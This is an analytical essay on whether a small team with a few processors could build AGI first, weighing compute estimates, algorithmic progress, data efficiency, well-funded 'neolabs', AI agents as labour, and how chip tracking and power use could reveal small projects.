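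Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. He means GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so his guess amounts to 2 × 10²² FLOP. A brain running at 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would perform that many operations in 32 years. His guess is therefore within the range, near the bottom.

He doesn't defend the number in the essay. He says only that it rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He points out that different designs turn compute into performance at different rates. In a 2020 study of language models, the transformer and an older design followed separate scaling curves, so he considers today's curves irrelevant to a new paradigm. That removes one reason to think he's wrong, but it doesn't show how much compute a new paradigm would need to reach a given level of performance.

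Operation counts also leave out memory. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, though he notes that real brain simulations often have trouble meeting these requirements. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his simulation, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step. Even at one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes. Ten H100s, the data-centre chips that Byrnes expects researchers to use, have about 0.8 terabytes of fast memory in total. His guess therefore requires that an AGI can work without most of the brain's stored detail or keep it in slower storage.

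### What evolution adds

The lifetime figure doesn't include any computing for the design of a newborn's brain, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. An AI developer may not be able to skip that search.

Cotra's report considers both possibilities. She asked how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates start from comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, her lifetime anchor starts from about 10²⁷ FLOP and ends at a median of about 10²⁸ after adjustments.

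This is much more than 10²⁴, although Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing rate is also 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The difference seems to be mostly an allowance for engineers doing worse than nature, as they often do in other technologies. Epoch AI adds that if the figure were low, anyone with as much compute as AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II, would have had a very good chance of building transformative AI. Cotra gives the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

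Her evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each did as much computing, on average, as a nematode worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take ten H100s tens of millions of times the age of the universe. She gives this anchor a 10% weight.

She puts 65% of her weight on estimates that combine the brain's speed with the data needs of existing neural networks. These estimates run from about 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, depending mainly on how long it takes to tell whether a change has improved the system. That may take a second when a model predicts words, but it could take years when a model learns skills whose results show up slowly. All of these figures are for 2020 methods and are far beyond any small team's reach.

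In the comments on Byrnes's essay, two people argued about which anchor to use. One had used a single lifetime, and the other asked why the answer shouldn't be closer to evolution's total. The first replied that evolution seems "insanely inefficient". The other granted this but pointed out that evolution also had far more data than any one person gets. They roughly agreed that both figures deserve some weight.

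The size of the genome helps decide between them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel points out that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold anything like a trained model. Patel thinks it is more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the training itself happens within a lifetime.

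If so, the amount of computing a human brain does in a lifetime is a reasonable guide to what the final training run would need, provided someone already has the brain's algorithm. Anyone who has to find that algorithm first would also need computing for the search, and the lifetime figure is a poor guide to how much.

### What present models take

By outside estimates, training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. Frontier developers seldom publish such numbers, so estimates for newer models rely on rougher information.

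Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters and their training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Training on ten trillion tokens would then take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and on a hundred trillion, 3 × 10²⁷. The true figure could be lower because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, or higher because developers now do a lot of further training after the initial training on text.

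These runs are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the plain lifetime figure of 10²⁴. Byrnes would say this shows how wasteful the present method is, while a skeptic would say the lifetime figure leaves out too much. The comparison can't settle who is right, but it does show how much computing AGI takes if GPT-6 Astra already counts as AGI.

### Ten processors

The table shows how long Byrnes's ten H100s would need for each of these estimates, and what renting them would cost at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour. During training, an H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, well below its advertised peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Ten of them perform 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day.

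| Training run | FLOP | Time on ten H100s | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 58 days | $28,000 |
| A commenter's figure for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 2.4 years | $420,000 |
| A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years | 10²⁴ | 7.9 years | $1.4 million |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 158 years | $28 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 4,000 years | $690 million |

Renting ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time costs about the same, so money limits a team more than time does. A lone researcher with savings could pay for the first run in the table, and a few well-off partners could pay for the next two, but GPT-4's run would require investors. These prices cover one successful run and exclude any failed runs before it.

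The commenter who suggested 3 × 10²³ FLOP put the price at roughly $200,000 in 2025. At the rate used in the table, that much compute takes about 208,000 chip-hours, which implies a rent of about 96 cents per chip-hour. At $3 per hour, the bill would be about $625,000, so the estimate is still within a factor of a few. It could be right for a team that gets more out of each chip, for instance by using less precise arithmetic. The commenter also expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years, or by a factor of nearly 1.5 each year, which is close to Genewein's figure for improvements in hardware.

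Byrnes's numbers aren't quite consistent. He expects training on ten H100s to take a couple of weeks, which comes to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of his other guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP. He also says that a single gaming processor might take many months, but at a quarter of an H100's speed it would need more than six years for 2 × 10²² FLOP. These differences don't matter much to his argument, since a guess of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But an error that large would change the training time on ten H100s from two months to a year and a half, and an error of a factor of a hundred would change it to sixteen years.

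### Waiting for present methods to get cheaper

GPT-4's training run was 1,000 times larger than the one Byrnes imagines. Ordinary algorithmic progress could close that gap without a new paradigm. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, this takes ln(1000)/ln(r) years. Genewein's range is a factor of three to six per year, which gives 6.3 years at the low end and 3.9 at the high end. Closing the gap in 1.7 years would require a 60-fold improvement each year, ten times the top of his range.

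Other estimates imply slower progress. Epoch AI cites a study of image recognition in which methods became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2018, slightly less than doubling each year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes about 11 years. Cotra assumed that efficiency would double only every two to three years, so the same gain would take 20 to 30 years.

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different kinds of AI and different periods, but the evidence is also limited. Greenblatt admitted in his exchange with Byrnes that people don't understand very well how much algorithms have improved since GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, or what the improvements were. He said much of the information is proprietary, so a small team can't assume it will have access to every improvement.

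At Genewein's rates, four years of progress since 2022 would have cut the compute needed to train a model with GPT-4's abilities by a factor of between 81 and about 1,300. Matching GPT-4 would now take between 1.5 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which ten H100s could do in between six weeks and two years. A small team may therefore already be able to train a model as capable as the world's best in 2023. But hardly anyone would now call that model AGI, and the frontier developers have applied the same improvements to much larger training runs.

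The yearly rates of algorithmic progress are evidence that a small team could build AGI after others have, but not that it could do so first. Researchers measure these rates by taking a level of performance that some model has already reached and finding how much less compute later models need to reach it, which they can't do for a capability that no model has yet. If a method becomes ten times more efficient and everyone has it, a team with ten chips can do what used to take a hundred, but a company with a hundred thousand chips gains by the same factor and keeps its relative lead.

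The later team may also depend on the earlier one's work. Patel argues that better data has driven most of the recent progress, and he cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Followers can get good data by collecting a leading model's answers through its public service, but they can't copy its developer's training tricks as easily. If he is right, later teams need less compute partly because they benefit from compute the leader has already used. A team building the first AGI would have no earlier AGI to collect answers from.

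A small team could still be first if it had an improvement of its own that cut the computing needed by a factor of a thousand or more. We can't tell from the published rates how likely that is, because they describe gains that spread through a whole field.

### Whether people learn from less data

The main reason to expect such an improvement is that people seem to learn from far less data than models do. This difference became a subject of dispute in 2026. Some take it as proof that today's methods are missing something major, while others think most of it comes from unfair comparisons.

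Patel argues that the difference is real. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though the low end of his figures gives about fifty-thousandfold. He also compares self-driving systems with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life count as training, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data.

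The other side replies that a teenager starts with a rich understanding of objects, motion and other people, while a new network starts with none. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much this understanding helps, using a simple video game that people could finish in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, keys and monsters so that players could no longer guess what anything was for, people needed more than 20 minutes. A trained language model has similar advantages and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once.

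Patel answers that this doesn't explain why trained models still need so much data for each new skill. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single type of office work, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Both observations can be true, because a skill that a model picks up from instructions lasts only for that session, and making it permanent takes more training.

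Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting all of this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If visual input is counted in bits instead, the gap disappears. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, which adds up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over twelve years of waking life. At roughly four bits per token, 30 trillion tokens of text hold less than a tenth as much information.

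However, most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people can manage without it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks, but that their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal. It also considers whether children learn faster because they can choose what to explore. In theory this could account for the entire gap, but what children choose doesn't look especially informative.

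The brain's size is another possible explanation, since larger models need less data to reach the same performance. DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla described a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The term with N is the error that comes from the model being too small, and the term with D is the error that comes from too little data. In the study, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between size and data in the best way, the size term comes out at β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its former value without making the total error any worse. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28),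 which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions, so people must be on a different curve. The calculation holds only for designs like those in the study, but those are the designs people propose to enlarge. It is good evidence that the brain does something current models don't, even if fairer comparisons shrink the gap considerably.

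But the basement scenario requires learning with less compute, which is not the same as learning from less data. The infinitely large model in the calculation saves data by using infinite compute. Practical methods often make the same trade to a lesser degree. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, scored above the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It learned a model of each game, used that model to plan ahead, and reused past experience, all of which take extra computation for every second of real play. It still failed badly at some games in which rewards are rare.

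A brain may do something similar when it remembers and imagines. If so, a machine that learned from as little data as a person might still need a large computer. Byrnes could be right anyway, because he bases his guess on what he thinks the brain computes, not on how much data it needs. But those computations would have to be few, and the best general estimate, Carlsmith's, is as compatible with a total 50 times larger than Byrnes's guess as it is with the guess itself.

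## Whether a small team could find, test and develop the idea

The prices in the table above cover one successful run by someone who already has the method. A small team would first have to find the method, paying for failed experiments as well as the one that works, and then turn a promising result into a working system. Nobody can say what this would cost for an undiscovered method, but researchers have begun to work it out for the methods behind today's language models.

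### What earlier ideas cost to find

Many past algorithmic improvements took little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used to pretrain two well-documented open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from text. For each improvement, he added up the computing operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware's speed.

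The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including versions trained only for comparison, and every model was trained on one machine with eight processors. A single H100 could repeat the work in a little over a day, for less than $60 at the rental price used above. Byrnes's imagined training run would use about five hundred times as much compute. Barnett found that researchers could still have made about half of the 36 improvements if they had been limited either to eight H100s or to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

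A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation. They produce the same results faster or with less memory, so a team can check them without training a whole model. Some do need many processors at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory across a cluster, used hardware about as fast as fifty H100s but needed few operations. A small team could rent that much hardware for an afternoon.

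Barnett acknowledges that his count is incomplete. Papers seldom mention failed experiments, so the researchers used more compute than he counted, though he adds that they could probably have managed with less. He also didn't count the earlier research behind each idea, or the later experiments that showed it still worked in much larger models. He could study only what companies publish, which leaves out whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret.

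The cost of failed attempts alone wouldn't have put the transformer out of a small team's reach. At today's rents, the transformer and a hundred failed projects of the same size would together cost less than $6,000. But the cost of a new improvement has nearly doubled each year, because the compute behind it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 annually while the computing that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of only 1.3. Barnett calculates that on this trend in compute, the median improvement of 2028, excluding those that need almost no computation, will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. The same trend implies roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for 2026, or about $220,000 in rent. A few well-off partners could afford that once, but a hundred failures of that size would cost them $22 million.

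Early work on a new paradigm might cost less than AI research does in 2026, though. Language models are a mature field, so a newcomer has to show a small gain over a large, well-tuned model, while someone working on a neglected approach has no such standard to beat. Researchers with bigger machines also tend to run bigger experiments, whether or not the idea requires them.

Cheap experiments can also come from a large organisation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, had eight authors. Nearly all of them worked at Google, so they had many expert colleagues to argue with and plenty of existing tools.

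### What small tests miss

A cheap, small-scale experiment helps only if its result carries over to a larger run, and for some of the most important ideas it does not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer compares the pieces of the text with one another directly. The researchers trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error.

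The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If this trend continues, the factor is about 77 at the amounts of compute that researchers used in 2017, and about 350 at the amounts they used in 2023. An improvement is scale-dependent if its advantage grows like this with the size of the run.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^−α for the old design and C^−β for the new one, where C is compute. Then an old-style run of size C uses more compute than an equally good new-style run by a factor proportional to

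C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the factor is constant and a test of any size gives the right answer. If β is larger, the factor grows with compute and can start below one. For example, a method might need four times as much compute as its rival at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but double its relative advantage with every tenfold increase in compute. It would draw level at 10¹⁹ FLOP and have a 64-fold advantage at 10²⁵. A team that could run only the smallest test would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise such methods only as a possibility, but nobody limited to small tests could know how many exist.

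The transformer was already about eight times better at the easier of the two error levels, so a small team would have noticed its advantage without knowing how much it would eventually be worth. That might be enough in the basement scenario. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10²² FLOP will train an AGI, a small team can afford to test its method at full size several times and doesn't need to predict how well it will scale. The team is more likely to overlook a method that shows no promise until the run is larger than it can pay for.

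Owners of large computers are better placed to find such methods as well as to run them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more compute makes a scale-dependent idea easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a very bad version would now obviously beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. An experimenter with a huge computer therefore needs less judgement to spot a good idea. New ideas also become findable once the largest runs are big enough for those ideas to help, and frontier developers reach that size first.

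The same evidence suggests that catching up would be slower. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small amounts of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain may have been only about 20 times, less than hardware improved over a similar period. So a team waiting for more efficient methods can't simply apply the field's yearly rate of improvement to its own small runs.

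A small team can count on better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of seven published model recipes and seven text collections that anyone can download, one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text made training 12 times more efficient than the oldest, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the recipes matter little, because many of their improvements exist to stop very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small tests can't show. But better text would be of little use to a team working on the kind of AI Byrnes expects, because that AI would hardly learn from human text.

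The factor of 350 is extrapolated far beyond the measurements, since Gundlach and colleagues' largest model is more than 100,000 times smaller than Patel's estimate for a frontier model. They also admit that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is more reliable than the extrapolated figures.

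### Skill as a substitute for compute

A small team might hope to make up for a small computer by using it better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for differences of this kind among 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and fitted the equation

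ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The term δ covers gains that all developers had made by the release date, ν covers effects specific to the developer, and ε covers what remains for the individual model. A developer's advantage is equivalent to multiplying its compute by 10^(ν/β). For Microsoft, ν was 1.41 and β was 0.79, which gives 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 61.

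This factor of 61 counts against small teams. Small developers would have needed 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to match its results. Every other major developer also came out ahead of the small ones, although for some, such as DeepSeek with a factor of 2.3, the difference could be due to chance.

Part of the advantage may come from larger models. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the calculation includes only the small model's compute. Mertens and colleagues say a developer's secret sauce could include such "teacher" models, along with good data and good engineering. A small team can also use a teacher if somebody else has built one.

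Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile turn compute into exam performance 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, and the equation can't explain why. Some of these models are probably just specialised for this sort of test, but so much variation suggests that experienced developers don't fully know what makes a training run go well, so a newcomer could still discover something.

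At the frontier, though, compute explains 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the best model in the data grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, which is enough by itself to account for the whole improvement in the top score. These numbers rely partly on outsiders' guesses about companies that don't publish their own figures, but compute was still the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left those guesses out. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the results are a weaker guide to the models of 2026.

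DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a skilled team making up for having less compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest version of Llama 3.1. At $2 per chip-hour, the run still cost $5.6 million, not counting experiments or salaries. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek's most helpful improvements work best at large scale, so a team with ten chips would have gained less from them.

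To be first, a small team would need an advantage of a thousandfold or more. Factors of 41 and 61 fall far short of that, even though they come from the extremes of a large sample. They compare people using the same paradigm, so they can't rule out a much greater gain from a new one, but they make it unlikely that a small team could be first just by training language models more cleverly.

### How much work follows the idea

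A small team that finds a far better method may still face years of engineering before it has an AGI. Byrnes expects this engineering to take at most 30 person-years. He offered little historical evidence for so small a number in *Foom & Doom 1*. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he finds some evidence in the history of language models, relying heavily on results from Gundlach and colleagues.

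He separates improvements to the core learning algorithm from everything else that people call algorithmic progress. He considers the transformer a huge advance, but thinks all the work on the core algorithm since 2018 adds up to less than another factor of ten, or about 30% a year. Other gains came from better data and from fitting the software to particular chips. Fitting the software to a chip might make a slapdash first version 20 times faster, but the gains end once the chip is fully used.

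As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published with its training code. It matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He says this is only one plausible way to divide up the total. But nanochat also shows that ordinary progress has made it possible for one person to match GPT-2 in three hours on one rented machine, seven years later.

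Byrnes cares about this because of an older disagreement over how much work it takes to make a new machine learning method efficient. He thinks people soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow, and that the evidence from language models mostly supports this. Others think people face a long series of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together make the method many times more efficient. If Byrnes is right, a team with the key idea could finish the job without a large number of engineers.

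This is a better argument for the small team than the one about bats and suitcases, because it comes from AI itself. But in the record Byrnes relies on, the key idea came first and an enormous increase in compute followed. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the transformer's advantage rises from single figures to hundreds only because developers kept scaling up their training runs. This history supports Byrnes on the amount of labour needed but counts against him on the amount of hardware.

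Byrnes also sets aside some of the work that made language models useful. He puts reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, in a separate category because he doesn't think efficiency is the right measure for it. A commenter on the first version of the essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that reinforcement learning lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it, which the commenter considered an efficiency gain by any reasonable definition, and that it made advanced mathematics and programming possible for language models. For judging what a small team could do, the commenter is right, because if a capability needs a further stage of training, somebody has to develop that stage, whatever category it belongs to.

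Byrnes says that he has never trained a large language model and that the analogy is weak evidence either way. He also mentions a study of image recognition that might show something different, which he hasn't checked. He thinks the new paradigm will support his argument even more strongly, partly because it will need so little compute that researchers can try things quickly. However, that low compute requirement is itself disputed.

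If the first school is right, anyone else who learned of the idea would also soon get close to the best possible version, so the small team would keep its lead only while the idea stayed secret, and perhaps for a few months after that.

### The small teams that exist

Investors now fund dozens of small teams with new ideas, whereas until recently arguments about such teams had few real examples to draw on. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", research laboratories that put scientific breakthroughs ahead of products. Their founders set them up over two years and raised $23 billion in total. Two venture capital firms give higher figures. Radical Ventures, in *The rise of the neolab*, counts more than 40 with $40 billion over three years, and Leonis Capital counts 119 with $94.3 billion since 2024. There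 is no agreed definition of a neolab.

Several of these laboratories are looking for what the basement scenario requires. Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, wants to train AI with much less data and compute. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* quotes its co-founder Ben Spector, then 25, as saying that "small teams of brilliant young people" win. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion in October 2026. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes what is evidently the same company as having a couple of dozen people and no product, which works out at around $40 million raised per person.

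Flapping Airplanes also has more modest aims than its name suggests. It is rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Spector's brother Asher, another co-founder, says that even 10% more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. That is still far short of a thousandfold gain. Stanciuc mentions two other companies with more radical plans. Flourish, which was seeking about $500 million in May, is working on brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March. An isolated inventor wouldn't have that much money, so LeCun hasn't contradicted what he said in 2015 about the one in Alaska, but he is now betting that a young company can overtake much larger ones with a different approach.

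Safe Superintelligence is the most instructive case. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and helped create several of the methods behind modern AI, co-founded it in June 2024 and has said little about its work since. The company gave Nvidia's engineers a rare look at its research, and Nvidia then invested $5 billion and agreed to supply hardware that should increase the company's compute tenfold. In Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026), Sutskever says the company has "research that is worthy of scaling up" and needs a big computer to do it.

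A small, secretive and highly talented group spent two years on a new approach and then wanted a much bigger machine. This is some evidence that a good idea isn't enough to produce a working system on modest hardware. It isn't conclusive, because a company that can get billions of dollars has little reason to be frugal, and Nvidia, which sells the machines, has a strong incentive to encourage the spending.

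Outsiders can't tell from what the neolabs have released whether any of them has found a much cheaper route to AGI. According to The Economist, slightly more than half have released any code, often just as a research demonstration, and fewer than 35% sell anything. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, offers a service for customising models, which is a product for the present paradigm.

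The neolabs do make a lone researcher less likely to be the one who finds the idea. Alexander argued that frontier developers neglect new paradigms as long as scaling works, which leaves an opening for outsiders. Dozens of well-paid teams are now working on those paradigms. If a few clever people could find a much cheaper method, those who find it are more likely to work at a neolab, with colleagues, investors and a data-centre contract, than alone at home.

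### One-person successes on puzzles

Individuals have still done surprisingly well on ARC Prize's earlier tests. Each puzzle in these tests shows a few coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer. With only 7 million parameters, it solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version, beating several language models many thousands of times its size.

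This is good evidence that the standard approach can be very wasteful for a particular task, and that one person can find a better one. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because the Tiny Recursive Model learned from this type of puzzle and does nothing else. It can't read the instructions for a different test or write a business plan. Programs have long beaten more general systems at narrow tasks, often with very little computing, because their designers could build the structure of the problem into them. An AGI's designer can't do that, because an AGI has to solve problems that nobody knows in advance.

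Johan Land achieved a much higher score on the second version, about 73%, in early 2026. His system sent each puzzle to leading commercial models in several ways and combined their answers. One person with a good idea briefly outdid the companies whose models he was using. But he needed those models, which took vast amounts of compute to develop, so his success doesn't show whether someone could reach the frontier independently.

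### AI agents as staff

Labour is much of what a small team lacks, and AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with a computer, can now supply some of it. A single engineer has used them to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Porting software of that size, which means remaking it in another language or for another system, would once have taken a team a long time.

A port is close to an ideal job for an agent, however, because the original program defines what the new one should do, and automatic tests can show within minutes whether the two behave alike. A researcher has no original to copy. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two AI papers that hadn't yet appeared, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both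 results. Repeating one case with a different developer's model produced much the same outcome.

Two papers are a small sample, and agents improve quickly. Still, the contrast is what one would expect, since agents are good at work a computer can check and weaker at deciding which experiment matters or whether a result means anything. Agents could now help a lone researcher with real insight get through engineering that used to need colleagues. But a researcher who lacks that insight will produce failed experiments faster, and may be more easily fooled with no colleagues to object.

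If agents could do half of the 30 person-years of work that Byrnes allows for, a team of five could finish in three years instead of six. That would make the small project noticeably more plausible. Agents would also help everyone else searching for the same method, including laboratories that can pay for many more of them.

### What open-weight models add

A small team can run its agents privately on open-weight models instead of relying on a company's service. Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The team can use them to write code, produce training examples and train smaller models. If Greenblatt is right that developers could combine a brain-like method with a language model, the team could get the language model for free.

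Hardware is a constraint, though. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, which is more than the fast memory of ten H100s. A lone researcher would have to use a smaller model or rent a larger cluster. Small teams also depend on companies with far more compute to keep training such models and giving them away. And if Byrnes is right that language models lack the core of intelligence, having a model's parameters would help a researcher find that core only as a tool in the search.

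A four-month delay in getting a new model mattered little while people did the research and models only helped. It would matter a great deal once a model could do research as well as a good scientist, because its developer could put it to work before anyone else had it. A thousand copies, each working at a human researcher's pace, would do 30 person-years of research in 11 days. A small team that got the same model four months later and could afford to run only ten copies would need three years to do the same work.

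## Who would notice, and when

The basement scenario requires a small team to find a cheap method and get it working without anyone noticing in time to respond. The companies that sell or rent the team its chips could notice, as could the utilities that supply its power, any investors, colleagues who know what the team is working on, and other researchers who read its papers or wonder why there are none. Eventually, the system's own actions could reveal it. Most of these signs are weaker for smaller projects, so people who could hardly miss a frontier developer's new data centre may have no chance of spotting ten processors in an office.

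### Chips and rented computing

Advanced AI chips depend on unusually few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with enough support could therefore track every new chip from the factory to its owner.

Nobody does this yet, but outsiders have learned a lot from public records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has found the buildings that house about 3 million, though it looked only for large sites. Of the chips it couldn't trace, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and nearly 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

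That helps someone worried about a secret cluster of a million chips, but not someone worried about a team that needs ten, because ten chips are only 1/340,000 of that last group. Gaming processors, which Byrnes thinks would be enough, aren't in these figures, and a shop that sells one has no reason to ask what it is for.

A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. Ten chips for two months is an ordinary order, so the company would need some other reason to look more closely. Automatic alarms haven't helped much so far. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect dangerous AI activity from open sources, quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag odd server behaviour: "we never really succeeded at that". Another interviewee expected more AI work to move to the cloud because memory prices had tripled between 2024 and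 early 2026. If so, more small projects will run on machines owned by cloud companies, which could at least answer questions about them later.

### Power and size

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus cluster needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 American households. Colossus had about 200,000 processors, so each accounted for about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, ten processors draw 15 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen households. A thousand draw 1.5 megawatts, and a hundred thousand draw 150 megawatts.

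Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They estimate that such a site draws about 10 megawatts, somewhat less than the Colossus rate implies. It stands out in satellite images because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size, while the cooling on a smaller data centre looks like that of a hotel or an office block. The evidence for this limit comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites.

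Koopmanschap and Barten admit that a single analysis is a weak basis for a threshold, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is determined to conceal it. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reached similar conclusions about size: 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 megawatts, would probably be too few to find by their power use, while a single site with 100,000 would probably be detectable. They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because most data centres do no AI work.

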